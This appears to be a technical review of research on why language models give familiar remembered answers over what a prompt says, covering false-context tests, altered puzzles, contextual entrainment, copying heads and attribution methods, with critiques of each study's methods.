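| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6 | 96.0 | 96.0 → 94.5 | 11.8 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7 | 72.5 | 84.6 → 53.8 | 50.6 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.0 | 53.4 | 64.4 → 43.4 | 70.8 |

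The study's main estimate, which comes from the second format, is that each unit of log-popularity lowers the odds of following the false sentence by 31% to 40%, depending on the model. With natural logarithms, one unit means about 2.7 times as many page views. The percentages refer to odds, so the change in probability is smaller. If a model follows the false sentence 90% of the time, the odds are 9 to 1. Lowering them by 31% gives 6.2 to 1, or 86%, and lowering them by 40% gives 5.4 to 1, or 84%.

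The 40% estimate comes from Gemini and is the least reliable of the five. Gemini almost always followed the false sentence, and its effect is no longer statistically significant if one counts replies that gave neither answer as keeping the remembered answer. The other four estimates range from 31% to 36%.

In the first format, most models were too close to 100% for popularity to make much difference. Llama was the exception, falling from 94.7% for the least viewed subjects to 72.0% for the most viewed. Some of its resistance may come from absurd statements, which a model can reject without a strong memory of the correct answer. For example, one statement names an Assyrian king from about 1800 BC as the father of the American politician Rand Paul.

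Every model followed the false sentence 100% of the time when told to use only the document. When told to use their own knowledge, the models again followed it less often for popular subjects. Llama's rate, for example, fell from 55.9% to 27.3%. The study concludes that the instruction has the largest effect, but DeepSeek's rate differed more between the first two formats (43 points) than between the two instructions (29 points), although those figures come from different sets of questions.

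The formats differ in more than the role of memory. In the second, the prompt already contains the remembered answer, so a model can keep it by copying its earlier reply. Copying alone wouldn't explain why models keep the remembered answer more often for popular facts, which suggests that stored knowledge also contributes. The message also includes a warning that a source disagrees, and the instruction to use the model's own knowledge comes with a warning that the document may contain errors. Either warning could make a model more sceptical. Repeating the tests with the same warning in every format would separate its effect from that of the earlier reply or the instruction.

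A rate from one format isn't a general measure of how strongly a model holds a fact. GPT-5.5 followed similar false sentences 98%, 84% or 6% of the time, depending on the format. Earlier studies also disagreed. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* cites one in which models kept the remembered answer about 47% of the time and another in which they followed the context about 96% of the time. It attributes the difference to the first study's method of swapping names in existing passages, which can leave the rest of the text inconsistent with the new name. This explanation is plausible, but the paper's experiments don't vary the quality of the passage.

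### Keeping a few words and randomising the rest

False statements introduce a rival answer, and instructions specify which source the model should use. Sun, Gai and colleagues (2025), in *Why and How LLMs Hallucinate*, kept some words of the original prompt and randomised the others to find out which words lead to an error.

One of their prompts describes a successful singer born in New York, whose name begins with "El". OLMo-7B completed the name as "Elton John", who is English, although "Elvis Crespo" would fit. Adding the sentence "He never watched the Lion King" made "Elton John" more likely. Elton John wrote songs for that film, but the added sentence gives no reason to think he is the singer.

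The basic measurement is the association between a subsequence s, which is a set of words in their original order but not necessarily next to each other, and an output o:

Ψ(o, s) = log( P(o appears in the output | s is in the prompt) / P(o appears in the output) )

The probabilities are over many different prompts. Nobody can run every possible prompt, so Sun and colleagues approximate them as follows:

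1. Make 512 variants of the original prompt by replacing random tokens with others that have similar internal representations, such as "Richard" for "Raymond".
2. Calculate Ψ for each single token of the original prompt, using the false answer as o, and keep the 20 tokens with the highest scores.
3. Extend each of these by one more token from the prompt, score the results and again keep the best 20. Repeat until the subsequence reaches the desired length.

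Randomising the prompt can reveal causes that single deletions miss. Suppose a model gives "Kim" a probability of 0.60 after "A famous singer in Pyongyang, North Korea, is", and either place name is enough to produce this answer. Deleting only "Pyongyang" or only "North Korea" might lower the probability to 0.55, so neither seems to matter much, but deleting both might lower it to 0.02. Some randomised prompts contain only one of the two names, so each name would show a strong association with "Kim".

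Randomising also helps with filler words, which made "a" the default answer in the average-rank procedure. If "a" appears in 60% of outputs whether or not the prompt contains "North Korea", its Ψ is log(0.60/0.60) = 0. If "Kim" appears in 30% of outputs when "North Korea" is present and in 1% overall, its Ψ is log(0.30/0.01) = 3.4.

Sun and colleagues tested the subsequences by placing them among random tokens or text written by other language models and counting how often the same false output returned. With half of the original tokens kept, the false output returned 42.5% of the time in OLMo-7B and 46.5% in a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. The best of the other attribution methods, which score each token's importance within the original prompt, reached 27.5% and 19.8%, respectively.

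They then searched Dolma, OLMo's training text, to see how often documents containing a subsequence also contained the false output. This share had a correlation of 0.72 with how often the subsequence reproduced the error in the model. The check connects the errors to training more directly than a ranking can, but neither measure is adjusted for how common the output is in general. A word that appears in most documents and most answers would score highly on both, even if it had no particular connection with the subsequence. Using Ψ for both measures would remove this effect.

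The theory behind the method explains an error by comparing the associations for the false answer with those for the right one. If the subsequences act independently, their Ψ values can be added up for each answer, and the model gives the false answer if that answer has the higher total. Overshadowing occurs when the false answer's associations are much stronger. Associations near zero for both answers suggest that the model knows little about the subject.

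This comparison assumes that both answers are about equally common overall, which is often wrong when one of them is famous. If "Elton John" appears in 1% of all outputs and "Elvis Crespo" in 0.01%, Elton John has an advantage of log(100) = 4.6 before the model processes any clue. The model could output Elton John even if the prompt's words are more strongly associated with Crespo. The experiments trace only the false outputs, so they don't show how often an ignored phrase such as "born in New York" had a usable association with the right answer.

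## Altered versions of well-known puzzles

Most of the measurements so far need a model's token probabilities or internal states, which developers of closed models often don't release. An experimenter who sees only a model's text can still test for overshadowing by changing a famous problem so that its right answer changes, then counting how often the model gives the famous answer anyway. The famous answer is Y_dom, the changed words are the subordinate cue, and the rest of the problem is the shared background. The model usually has to work out the new answer to an altered puzzle, whereas MemoTrap's proverb prompts contain the required word.

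### A dead cat, Kaplan and Bengio

Zhang and colleagues included three early examples in their 2025 paper, from models whose training data they couldn't inspect. One uses Schrödinger's thought experiment, in which a radioactive source may or may not trigger the death of a cat in a sealed box. The familiar answer is that the cat has a 50% chance of being alive when someone opens the box. The researchers asked OpenAI's GPT-4o about a cat that was already dead when it went in. GPT-4o correctly answered 0% to a short question about "Schrödinger's box", but answered 50% to a longer prompt that listed the contents of the box one by one.

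Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to relative length, because the word "dead" stayed the same while the text around it grew. But the longer prompt also describes the experiment in more detail, so it looks more like the famous version. Padding the short question with unrelated sentences would test whether length alone has this effect.

In another example, DeepSeek-V3 wrongly named Kaplan, the lead author of a better-known paper on scaling laws, as the author of "Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures". The printed output is "Kaplan, Yi Tay", and Tay is the first author of the paper in question, so the answer may have been half right. In the third example, a Qwen chat model answered "Yoshua Bengio" to the question about a famous African researcher in machine learning.

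These are single examples. A model that samples its output may answer differently the next time, and the paper doesn't report repeated runs. The Kaplan and Bengio cases also lack any check that the model knew a right answer.

### Disguised problems and a reversed one

*How Reliable Are LLMs When It Comes to Playing Dice?* (Avena, Bet and Busoni, 2026) tested models from eight companies, including ChatGPT 5.4, Gemini 3.1, DeepSeek V3.2 and Grok 4. It used two configurations from each company, one that writes out its reasoning before answering (a chain of thought) and one that doesn't. Each of the 16 configurations answered 20 counterintuitive probability problems and 50 standard textbook exercises, four times each. The average score, out of 1, was 0.59 on the counterintuitive problems and 0.96 on the standard ones.

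That gap doesn't measure overshadowing, because the two sets contain different problems. Many of the counterintuitive problems would mislead a person who had never seen a similar one.

A closer comparison tests models on well-known paradoxes and on disguised versions that put the same logic into a different story. The models were almost perfect on the classics, apart from Simpson's paradox, but their performance fell by an average of over 20% on the disguised versions. Because the logic is the same, a model that applied the famous solution would still get the disguised problem right. The decline therefore shows that familiar wording helps, but it isn't evidence that a remembered answer overrode the prompt. It may understate how much familiar wording helps, because some of the stronger models recognised the original problem despite the disguise.

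The evidence of an override comes from a version of the Monty Hall problem that Avena and colleagues altered to reverse the answer. In the classic problem, a contestant picks one of three doors, one of which hides a car. The host, who knows where the car is, opens another door to reveal a goat and lets the contestant switch to the remaining door. Switching wins two times out of three.

In the altered version, the doors hide a car and two sheep, and the contestant wants one particular sheep, because a billionaire will pay a great deal to get it back. The host can't tell this "golden sheep" from the ordinary one. He opens a door at random from those that the contestant didn't choose and that hide a sheep, and the sheep turns out to be the ordinary one. The contestant's door was equally likely to hide any of the three:

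| Behind the chosen door | Chance that the host then reveals the ordinary sheep | Combined probability |
|---|---|---|
| Golden sheep | 1 | 1/3 |
| Ordinary sheep | 0 | 0 |
| Car | 1/2 | 1/6 |

The combined probabilities add up to 1/2, so the chosen door hides the golden sheep with probability (1/3) / (1/2) = 2/3, and the contestant should stay.

Several models wrongly answered "switch", which is the right answer to the famous version, as overshadowing predicts. But Avena and colleagues don't report how many models or runs gave that answer. The prompt offered three options (switch, don't switch or equivalent), so random guessing would produce "switch" a third of the time. The altered problem is also harder to solve from scratch than the original, and some models may have tried to calculate the answer and made a mistake.

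The 20% figure may include the Monty Hall variant. Avena and colleagues left a variant of the two-envelope paradox out of the average because it was too different from the original, but they don't mention leaving out the Monty Hall variant. If it is included, an override could account for a small part of the decline.

### Riddles with the trick removed

In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test of altered problems. They collected 30 riddles from the internet and changed a few words in each so that the plain answer became the right one. In one original, a cowboy rides into town on Sunday, stays one night and rides out on Sunday, which is possible because his horse is called Sunday. In the altered version he rides out on Monday, so no trick is needed to explain the timing.

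Nine models answered each of the 60 questions ten times, without extended thinking (the setting in which a model reasons at length before it answers). They got 84.9% of the originals right but 50.7% of the altered versions. The table shows percentages for five of the nine models. "Recalled" is the share of the original riddles that the model could complete almost word for word from the first 40% of the text.

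| Model | Original riddles correct | Altered riddles correct | Altered riddles answered with a trick | Recalled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.7 | 34.6 | 77.8 | 43 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.0 | 86.0 | 3.4 | 43 |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0 | 43.3 | 68.4 | 30 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.8 | 57.4 | 37.3 | 10 |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 73.5 | 50.7 | 41.8 | 3 |

(The fourth column comes from a statistical model fitted to the responses.)

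The recall test gives some evidence that memorized text contributes to the errors. Across models and riddles, each one-standard-deviation increase in recall was associated with 43% higher odds of solving the original and 24% lower odds of solving the altered version. General ability wouldn't produce this pattern, because it should help with both versions.

Memory can't be the whole explanation, however. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro recalled the same share of riddles, but Gemini solved more than twice as many of the altered ones. Gemini could evidently recall the famous versions but usually didn't base its answers on them.

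Fascendini and colleagues found that 90.8% of the errors on altered riddles used a trick. These errors made up about 45% of all answers to those riddles. This isn't quite an overshadowing rate, because they recorded only the type of reasoning. A model that invented a new pun would count the same as one that reused the familiar trick of naming the horse Sunday. Their main answer key also accepts a few famous answers that still fit the altered riddles, including the horse's name in the Monday version. Counting how often a response repeats the original riddle's answer, and how often that answer is wrong, would give the rate directly.

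The researchers also gave the riddles to 100 people, who got 50.5% of the originals and 80.5% of the altered versions right. People can therefore answer the altered questions, but the result doesn't show that people resist a remembered answer better than models do, because few participants seem to have known the riddles. The researchers excluded the eight responses from people who did.

### Whether extended reasoning helps

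A model that reasons before answering has more chances to detect a changed word. In the probability study, the reasoning configurations did clearly better on the counterintuitive problems, with one notable exception, Mistral Large 3. ChatGPT 5.4 Thinking scored highest, at 0.84. The largest declines on disguised classics were in configurations without reasoning, such as GLM 5 and Grok 4.

Avena and colleagues describe comparing two settings of the same model, but their results mention both Qwen 3.5 Flash and Qwen 3.5 Plus, and both Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1, so some comparisons may be between different models. They also don't separate the answers to the reversed Monty Hall problem by setting, so their results don't show whether reasoning stopped models from saying "switch".

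Reasoning did not clearly protect models when Avena and colleagues added a wrong answer to the prompt. Mistaken solutions written by another model were the most damaging, reducing scores by 34% on average. These errors come from the prompt, not from memory, but they show that a model can reason at length and still accept a bad argument.

*PHANTOM RECALL* (Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues, 2025) tested older models on 149 altered versions of 25 classic puzzles, each with a new answer. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 solved 59.7% of them and GPT-4o solved 29.5%. o3 solved 48 puzzles that GPT-4o missed, and GPT-4o solved three that o3 missed. The paper treats this as a comparison of thinking with non-thinking, but the two models also differ in other ways. o3 still missed 60 of the altered puzzles, although the leading models were close to perfect on the originals.

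Models from early 2026 therefore still have difficulty with altered puzzles when they answer without extended thinking. Extended thinking probably reduces the difficulty, but it is uncertain by how much. A direct test would give one current model the same reversed problems with thinking on and off, and count how often it gives the original puzzle's answer in each setting.

### Misreading, typing errors and other explanations

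*Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026) uses the term weak inhibitory control for a model's tendency to keep following a learned pattern when the context has changed. In psychology, the term means difficulty suppressing a default response. It fits the altered-puzzle results, but a model may also give the famous answer for other reasons.

A model might misread the altered word in any problem, famous or not. Putting the same logic into an unfamiliar story checks for this. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) tested models on 97 well-known puzzles and trivial versions of them, and the models did much better on the original puzzles. For the control, o1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash rewrote each trivial version with a new setting but the same logic and answer. If a model fails in the familiar setting and succeeds in the new one, a general inability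 to read or solve the question can't explain the failure. The study also separately counted wrong solutions that almost exactly repeated the original puzzle's solution, and this count is closer to an overshadowing rate than accuracy is.

The wording of a question can also lead a reader to expect a trick. One altered riddle describes a boat with more than one person on board and asks "How is that possible?" Nothing needs explaining, so a reader may look for a catch without remembering any riddle. *A suite of LMs comprehend puzzle statements* (2026) reports that people and weaker models both have particular trouble with questions that might call for an inference. Replacing "How is that possible?" with a neutral question, such as "On what day did he leave, and why?", would help measure this effect.

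A model could also detect the change but treat it as a typing error, and answer the question it infers the user meant to ask. An experimenter can test for this by stating in the prompt that the wording is deliberate, or by asking the model to restate the facts before it answers. If the model writes that the cat is dead and then gives it a 50% chance of being alive, it hasn't simply missed the word. If the error disappears once the prompt confirms the wording, the better explanation is that the model had treated the change as a typing error.

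Mukhopadhyay and colleagues gave five open models related instructions, such as not to make assumptions about missing information. Accuracy rose by 4.7 to 10.1 percentage points, but the best model still reached only 56.4%. The small gains suggest that unwanted assumptions aren't the main cause of the errors, although these instructions didn't tell the models that the changes were intentional.

Errors can also come from general habits. *Load-Bearing Context* (2026) tests three models on puzzles from the UK Linguistics Olympiad, in which the solver infers the rules of an unfamiliar language from translated examples. The paper removes some examples and looks for answers that contradict the altered puzzle. A model can't have derived such an answer from the remaining examples, but it could have memorised the published solution or followed the patterns of a more common language. The paper proposes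 newly written puzzles in extinct languages as one way to distinguish these explanations.

If an altered puzzle has entered the training data, a model may recall the altered answer and appear to have read the question carefully. Fascendini and colleagues published all 30 of their pairs with answers, so future models may learn them. An experimenter can avoid this by writing new alterations after the model's training has ended. The experimenter can also test the model on the original puzzle, because a model that has learned the altered version too well may give the altered answer to the original.

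### A matched set of four versions

Testing a model on four versions of one problem would distinguish between most of these explanations. For the Monty Hall problem, the versions would pair each of two stories (the doors and an unfamiliar one) with each of two sets of rules (the classic ones and those with the golden sheep). The percentages here are invented.

| Story | Rules | Right answer | Model answers "switch" |
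|---|---|---|---|
| Doors | Classic | Switch | 95% |
| Unfamiliar | Classic | Switch | 75% |
| Doors | Golden sheep | Stay | 60% |
| Unfamiliar | Golden sheep | Stay | 20% |

With the classic rules, the familiar story raises correct answers by 20 percentage points, the kind of help that the disguised problems measure. With the golden-sheep rules, it raises the famous wrong answer by 40 points. If the model were just bad at the calculation, the last two rows would be about the same. The relative overshadowing rate for the doors is 60 / 95 = 0.63, which an experimenter can calculate from the model's text alone.

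A cue can affect a model without changing its answer, and the text of the answer won't show this effect. *The Model Says Walk* (2026) measures it with a question about whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away. The short distance suggests walking, but the car has to be there to get washed. Six of seven models preferred "walk" in all six wordings of the question. The control question is about a coffee shop, where walking makes sense, and both versions vary the distance. At a given distance, the odds of "walk" relative to "drive" were lower for the car wash than for the coffee shop, by a factor of between about 7 and 24,000 depending on the model. All seven models therefore responded to the difference between the two errands, but in six of them the response was too weak to change the answer at 100 metres.

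## Testing whether a persistent token reflects background knowledge

With an altered puzzle, the experimenter knows the right answer before running the model. An experimenter using the average-rank procedure has no such answer to check against, and treats whichever token stays near rank 1 across altered prompts as the familiar answer. But a token can stay there because few words in the prompt affect the output, because the model is copying it from the prompt, or because the model ranks it highly in almost any context. The alterations can also produce text that the model handles in unusual ways. The experimenter can test for each of these problems, often with only a few extra prompts.

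### Most deletions change little

Melamed, McCabe and Huang (2025), in *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models*, measured the influence of each token in a prompt by deleting it. They mainly studied machine-generated prompts that look like gibberish, but they repeated the measurement on ordinary text. For each prompt x, they sampled n continuations d_1, …, d_n from the model and calculated

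s_i = (1/n) Σ_j [ log p(d_j|x) − log p(d_j|x without token i) ]

This score estimates the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another. A score of zero means the continuations are as likely as before, and a score of 2.3 means they are typically about ten times less likely. The table shows the three highest scores for three ordinary prompts. The first two come from a small model trained on children's stories, and the third from Pythia-1.4B.

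| Prompt | Highest | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bob proudly showed them the picture he had just printed. | full stop, 17.82 | "Bob", 1.07 | "picture", 0.94 |
| Tom was nice and they played together in the grass. | full stop, 14.80 | "Tom", 7.65 | "played", 2.13 |
| Construct a web address for a book recommendation website. | full stop, 4.00 | "Construct", 2.04 | "book", 1.74 |

In the first prompt, the full stop scores 17 times as high as "Bob". Melamed and colleagues attribute this to its position, since the last token strongly affects what the model predicts next. Without the full stop, the model would probably finish the sentence about the picture instead of starting a new one.

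One study of models with up to three billion parameters found that, in ordinary prompts, one token had an outsized influence and most of the others had very little. If that is typical, a predicted token would normally stay at rank 1 after most deletions from the prompt, whether it is right or wrong. However, the study measured influence on whole continuations rather than on a single predicted token, and it didn't separate prompts that the models answered correctly from those they got wrong.

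An experimenter can get a baseline by applying the same deletions to prompts that the model answers correctly. Suppose the familiar wrong answer stays at rank 1 after 88% of deletions in overshadowed prompts. If right answers stay there after 85% of deletions in the baseline prompts, persistence is almost no evidence of overshadowing. If the baseline is 60%, the difference of 28 percentage points needs an explanation. The two sets of prompts should have similar lengths and similar gaps between the top two answers, because a token with a probability of 0.95 will stay at rank 1 after changes that would displace one that leads by 0.40 to 0.35. The experimenter should count deletions of the final token separately.

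A second baseline keeps the cue and changes the background. If a model names a singer for "A famous singer in South Korea is" and a politician for "A famous politician in South Korea is", it can evidently use the occupation in this sentence. If the same swap makes no difference for North Korea, the failure must have something to do with North Korea rather than a general insensitivity to occupations. The cause may be a strong association with Kim Jong Un, but the model may also simply not know any North Korean singers.

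### Words that the model copies from the prompt

Niu, Yuan and colleagues (2025) found in *Llama See, Llama Do* that language models are more likely to produce a token if it has already appeared in the prompt, even when it has nothing to do with the question. They call this contextual entrainment. They placed a related fact, an unrelated fact, a false statement about something else or a single random word before a factual question, and compared the token scores with those for the question alone. For example, one prompt had the word "Promotion" before a question about the colour of mangoes.

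In GPT-2 XL and four Llama models, tokens from the added text became more likely in every condition. Their probabilities were usually between 0.00001 and 0.001 without the text, and could rise 10- to 100-fold with it. A learned association with the question can't explain the increase for random words.

The next table gives Llama-3.1-8B's results on questions about capital cities. The distractor is a wrong answer that the added text makes more likely. The last column gives the results after Niu and colleagues switched off 36 of the model's 1,024 attention heads.

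| Measurement | Question alone | With distracting text | With the text, heads off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead of the right answer, in logits | 10.76 | 7.69 | 13.20 |
| Average rank of the right answer | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Average rank of the distractor | 1,756.7 | 37.5 | 1,289.6 |

The distracting text reduced the right answer's lead by 3.07 logits, which made the distractor about 22 times as likely relative to the right answer. The top answer didn't change, because the model had learned the capitals well, but an effect of that size could change it when the lead is smaller. In three of the four cases that Huang and colleagues corrected with circuits, the familiar answer also appeared in the prompt and led by only 0.75 to 3.02 logits. Copying could therefore account for the whole lead in those cases, although they come from a much smaller model with different prompts.

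To estimate how much copying contributes, one can put the suspected word in an unrelated sentence before a prompt that doesn't otherwise contain it. In the "Shard Relic" case, "Output" led "St" by 2.62 logits. If inserting "Output" before a comparable prompt raised its lead over the correct answer by 0.5 logits, copying would account for about a fifth of the original lead. If the increase were 3 logits, copying alone could explain the original lead. The inserted word should have the same form as the answer, because "output" and "Output" can be different tokens.

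This estimate has to come from the model under test. Kukreja, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *Better and Worse with Scale*, repeated the entrainment experiment with Cerebras-GPT models of different sizes. A random word before the question raised that word's own logit by 0.82 in the smallest model (111 million parameters) and by 1.97 in the largest (13 billion). When the prompt instead contained a false answer to the question, such as "The capital of Germany is Munich", the boost to that answer fell from 9.69 in the smallest model to 2.30 in the largest. They found the same two trends in the Pythia family. So if the familiar answer is also in the prompt, overshadowing could increase with model size partly because of stronger copying.

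### What the copying heads do

Switching off attention heads can give an ambiguous result, although it seems like a more direct test for copying. To find the 36 heads, Niu and colleagues trained an on/off switch for each head to widen the right answer's lead over the distractor while turning off as few heads as possible. They then tested the selected heads on questions the search hadn't used. With those heads off, the right answer's lead was larger than it had been without any distracting text, so switching them off did more than cancel the distraction.

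Another problem is that switching off these heads can lower the rank of recalled words as well as copied ones, so a persistent token that falls could have been either. In one of their examples, they gave the false statement "The capital city of Germany is Moscow" and then asked for the capital of Nigeria. "Berlin" ranked second and "Moscow" fourth, but with the heads off they fell to 53rd and 68th. "Berlin" wasn't in the prompt, so it must have come from what the model knows about Germany.

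Niu and colleagues also found different sets of heads for different kinds of question, from 30 heads for questions about countries' languages to 110 for questions about products' makers. *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that Niu and colleagues searched for heads in only one model. It also reports that entrainment affects the opinions models express, so the effect isn't limited to factual answers.

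Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *The Intrusion Pathway*, distinguish two kinds of copying. In induction, a model that has seen A followed by B predicts B when it sees A again. In what they call parroting, the model promotes B without needing a second A. To separate the two, they replaced the first A with another token, C, so that "A B … A" became "C B … A". This removes the match but leaves B in the same position.

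They measured how strongly each head's output pushed towards B. In the five models they tested, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, the copying heads kept 7% to 26% of their push after the change, while heads selected for induction kept −1% to 4%. Most of the copying by the copying heads therefore depended on the repeated token, but some did not. Removing repeated phrases from a prompt will reduce copying but not eliminate it if the answer is still in the prompt.

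Copying also doesn't explain all of irrelevant text's effect on an answer. In one of the paper's examples, adding an unrelated sentence about computers to a question about Germany's capital lowered the logit of "Berlin" by 2.3. But across the five models, blocking eight copying heads from reading irrelevant text changed the right answer's logit by no more than 0.11. Kukreja and colleagues traced part of the loss to other heads, which passed on less support from the question when irrelevant text was present. This difference was much smaller when they compared the irrelevant text with filler of the same length, so the added length seems to be part of the cause.

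Zhang and colleagues found that overshadowing increases with the length of the shared background. A longer background adds associations with the familiar answer, but it may also weaken the right answer just by making the prompt longer. Padding the prompt with unrelated text would measure the effect of length alone.

### Preferences that involve no facts

A model can also strongly prefer one answer when no fact makes it better than the others. Huang and Liu (2026), in *When Every Choice Is Correct*, asked models for a number between 1 and 30. Any whole number in that range is a valid answer, and an even split would give each of them 3.3% of the probability. Qwen3-4B gave 79% to 17, and a related version gave it 82%. The larger Qwen3-8B gave 53% to 15 and 47% to 17. (These percentages count only the valid numbers written as digits.)

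If we deleted words from such a prompt, 17 might well stay at rank 1, but it would be misleading to say that a fact about the prompt's subject was overriding the prompt. The preference must come from the model's training, perhaps because of people's habits in choosing numbers, but the study doesn't identify its source.

Even this preference depended on the prompt. When the range was 1 to 40, Qwen3-4B gave 17 in only 2% of sampled replies to the wordings that met the study's selection rule. Setting one neuron's activation to zero raised this to 77%. An edit inside a model can therefore change its answer even when there is no stored fact to suppress or release. In a separate experiment, another edit changed 17 to 15. Both answers start with the token "1", so measuring only the first token would have missed the change.

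In 2021, Zhao, Wallace and colleagues described a way to measure such preferences in *Calibrate Before Use*. They were using GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, to classify text, and found that it favoured some labels regardless of the text. They kept the instructions and examples in the prompt but replaced the text with a content-free string such as "N/A". They then used the resulting probabilities to correct the model's answers on real text. In its simplest form, the corrected score is

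log p(y|original prompt) − log p(y|content-free prompt)

This is similar to R-PMI, but it removes all the content instead of one cue, so it measures how much of a token's probability depends on the content. The table applies this to the singer example, using invented probabilities.

| Prompt | "Kim" | "a" |
|---|---|---|
| A famous singer in North Korea is | 0.40 | 0.15 |
| A famous N/A in N/A is | 0.002 | 0.30 |
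| A famous N/A in South Korea is | 0.10 | 0.15 |

Compared with the content-free prompt, "a" scores log(0.15 / 0.30) = −0.69, so the correction removes the filler word that the average-rank rule selected in the earlier example. "Kim" scores log(0.40 / 0.002) = 5.30, but it already scores log(0.10 / 0.002) = 3.91 when the prompt mentions South Korea, where "Kim" is also a common surname. Only the remaining 1.39 is specific to the original prompt. If we had compared against the content-free prompt alone, we would have attributed all 5.30 to the original prompt's content and missed that most of it could come from the surname.

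"N/A" is unusual in the middle of a sentence, so the result could depend on the choice of string. Zhao and colleagues averaged over several content-free inputs for this reason.

An invented name is a more natural replacement. *Contrastive Projection* (Tuomi, 2026) compared prompts about real and fictional subjects in Phi-2. Two of the prompts were about the heights of Mount Cook in New Zealand and the imaginary Mount Silverhorn. The model gave a specific height for each, and the uncertainty of the next-token distribution, measured by its entropy, was almost the same (2.14 and 2.36), so the distribution alone didn't show which height the model had recalled and which it had made up.

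Tuomi then subtracted the model's internal state for one prompt from its state for the other and used the logit lens to see which tokens the difference favoured. These included "volcano" and "climbers" for the real mountain, but were ordinary numbers such as "1100" and "1200" for the invented one. When Tuomi similarly paired real scientists with an invented name of the same length in tokens, the difference favoured "alternating" for Tesla and "gravity" for Newton, but mostly name fragments and unrelated tokens for the invented person. These examples are hand-picked, and a missing word doesn't prove that the model lacks the knowledge. Still, the comparison is a useful check for a persistent token. If "Kim" stays at rank 1 when an invented country replaces North Korea, knowledge about North Korea can't be keeping it there.

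### Deletion, masking and substitution

Erasure methods explain an output by removing parts of the input. Their common weakness is that the output may change either because the model has lost information or because the remaining text looks unlike anything in its training data. The risk depends on how one removes the cue.

| Method | Result | What else changes |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | A famous in North Korea is | The grammar breaks, and every later token moves forward |
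| Masking | A famous ___ in North Korea is | The prompt looks like a fill-in-the-blank exercise |
| Substitution | A famous dancer in North Korea is | "Dancer" has its own associations |

Small changes in a prompt's form can have large effects inside a model. Tuomi compared "The hot dog was" with "The cold dog was" by subtracting their internal states. At layer 20 of Phi-2, the difference favoured food words. Changing "The" to "the" at the start of the second prompt moved the highest-ranked food word from fourth to thirteenth and put "sold" and "more" at the top. The effect was large because the first token's internal state was about 20 times as large as the others'. The food words recovered by layer 24, so the change may have little effect on the final answer, but it would distort a measurement taken at a middle layer.

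The average-rank procedure deletes the first token along with the others, so one of its rankings may reflect this effect.

A good substitute has the same number of tokens and the same grammatical role as the original word, and it leaves the first and last tokens unchanged. Using several substitutes reduces the influence of any one word's associations. Tuomi compared "hot dog" with "cold dog", "angry dog", "old dog", "pet dog" and "stray dog" and averaged the differences. In Pythia-1.4B, the highest-ranked food word at "dog" came eighteenth in the comparison with "cold dog" alone and fourth in the average. For the singer prompt, one could use "dancer", "painter" and "athlete" and check whether the familiar answer stays first with each.

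However, a fluent prompt isn't necessarily a good match. *Prompts have evil twins* (Melamed, McCabe and colleagues, 2023) sampled a model's outputs for a prompt and searched for strings of tokens that would make the same outputs likely. It also asked GPT-4 to guess the original prompt from the outputs. For "Describe the star formation process", GPT-4 suggested "What leads to the creation of new stars?", which had a KL divergence of 16.3 from the original. A garbled string of word fragments had a divergence of only 4.4, so its effect on the model's outputs was much closer to that of the original prompt.

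The garbled strings came from a long search for that effect, so they don't show that deleting a random token is harmless. In the same study, replacing random tokens damaged ordinary prompts less than garbled ones, which again suggests that many words in ordinary prompts have little influence. But the garbled strings do show that experimenters shouldn't assume two prompts are equivalent to a model because they look equivalent to a person.

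The best approach is to use all three methods on the same cue and compare the results. If "Kim" stays at rank 1 both after deleting "singer" and after replacing it with "dancer" or "painter", the result doesn't depend on broken grammar. If "Kim" stays first only after the deletion, the damaged sentence may be the reason. For any of the methods, making the same edit to a prompt the model answers correctly shows how much disruption to expect from the edit itself.

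### Whether attribution tools can separate the sources

Context attribution methods score each part of a prompt for how much it contributed to the output. In *Disentangling In-Weight and In-Context Learning for Contributive Attribution*, Trinh, Zhu and Szyller are testing whether current methods can also be used to determine if an answer came from the prompt or from the model's weights. Their Aalto University poster describes the research as a work in progress.

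Their benchmark has 1,987 multiple-choice questions about cybersecurity. Each question comes with several pieces of text. The model saw some of them in fine-tuning and sees the others for the first time in the prompt, so the researchers know which information it could already have stored. They measure whether the model relies on the text a method ranks highest, whether those rankings stay the same after fine-tuning, and whether the method can separate stored from new information.

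On the last measure, the scores are close to random. Fine-tuning also changes the rankings, so a model's stored knowledge can affect how much credit a method gives to text in the prompt. The influence of stored knowledge is hard to separate from that of the prompt because removing text the model has memorised may not change the answer, in which case the text gets a low score, as irrelevant text does. Until a method does better on known cases, its scores shouldn't be used as evidence that a persistent answer came from the weights.

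### The same distinction with different tokens

Another way to look for background knowledge is to read which tokens a model's internal state favours before the model answers. Tuomi tested how stable these readings are by comparing five Pythia models with 410 million parameters each. The models had the same design and training data and differed only in the random numbers that set their initial weights (the seed).

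Tuomi used four pairs of prompts that differed in sentiment, temperature, time or nationality. For example, the nationality pair described one person who grew up in Paris speaking French and another who grew up in Tokyo speaking Japanese. For each pair and each model, Tuomi subtracted one prompt's internal states from the other's and listed the ten tokens that the difference favoured most.

On average, two models shared only one or two of their top ten tokens. The average Jaccard index between their lists was 0.08, and lists of ten that share one token have an index of 1/19, or 0.05, while those that share two have 2/18, or 0.11. But the difference favoured words for the intended concept over words for its opposite in all 20 combinations of model and prompt pair.

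Part of the disagreement between the lists may come from the choice of prompts. Tuomi recommends reading both prompts at the same word, because different words add their own surface features to the result. Only the sentiment pair follows this rule, while the other three pairs are read at the word that differs, such as "hot" and "cold". The sentiment lists still varied greatly, with "capture" near the top in one model and "tail" in another, so the choice of prompts can't fully explain the disagreement.

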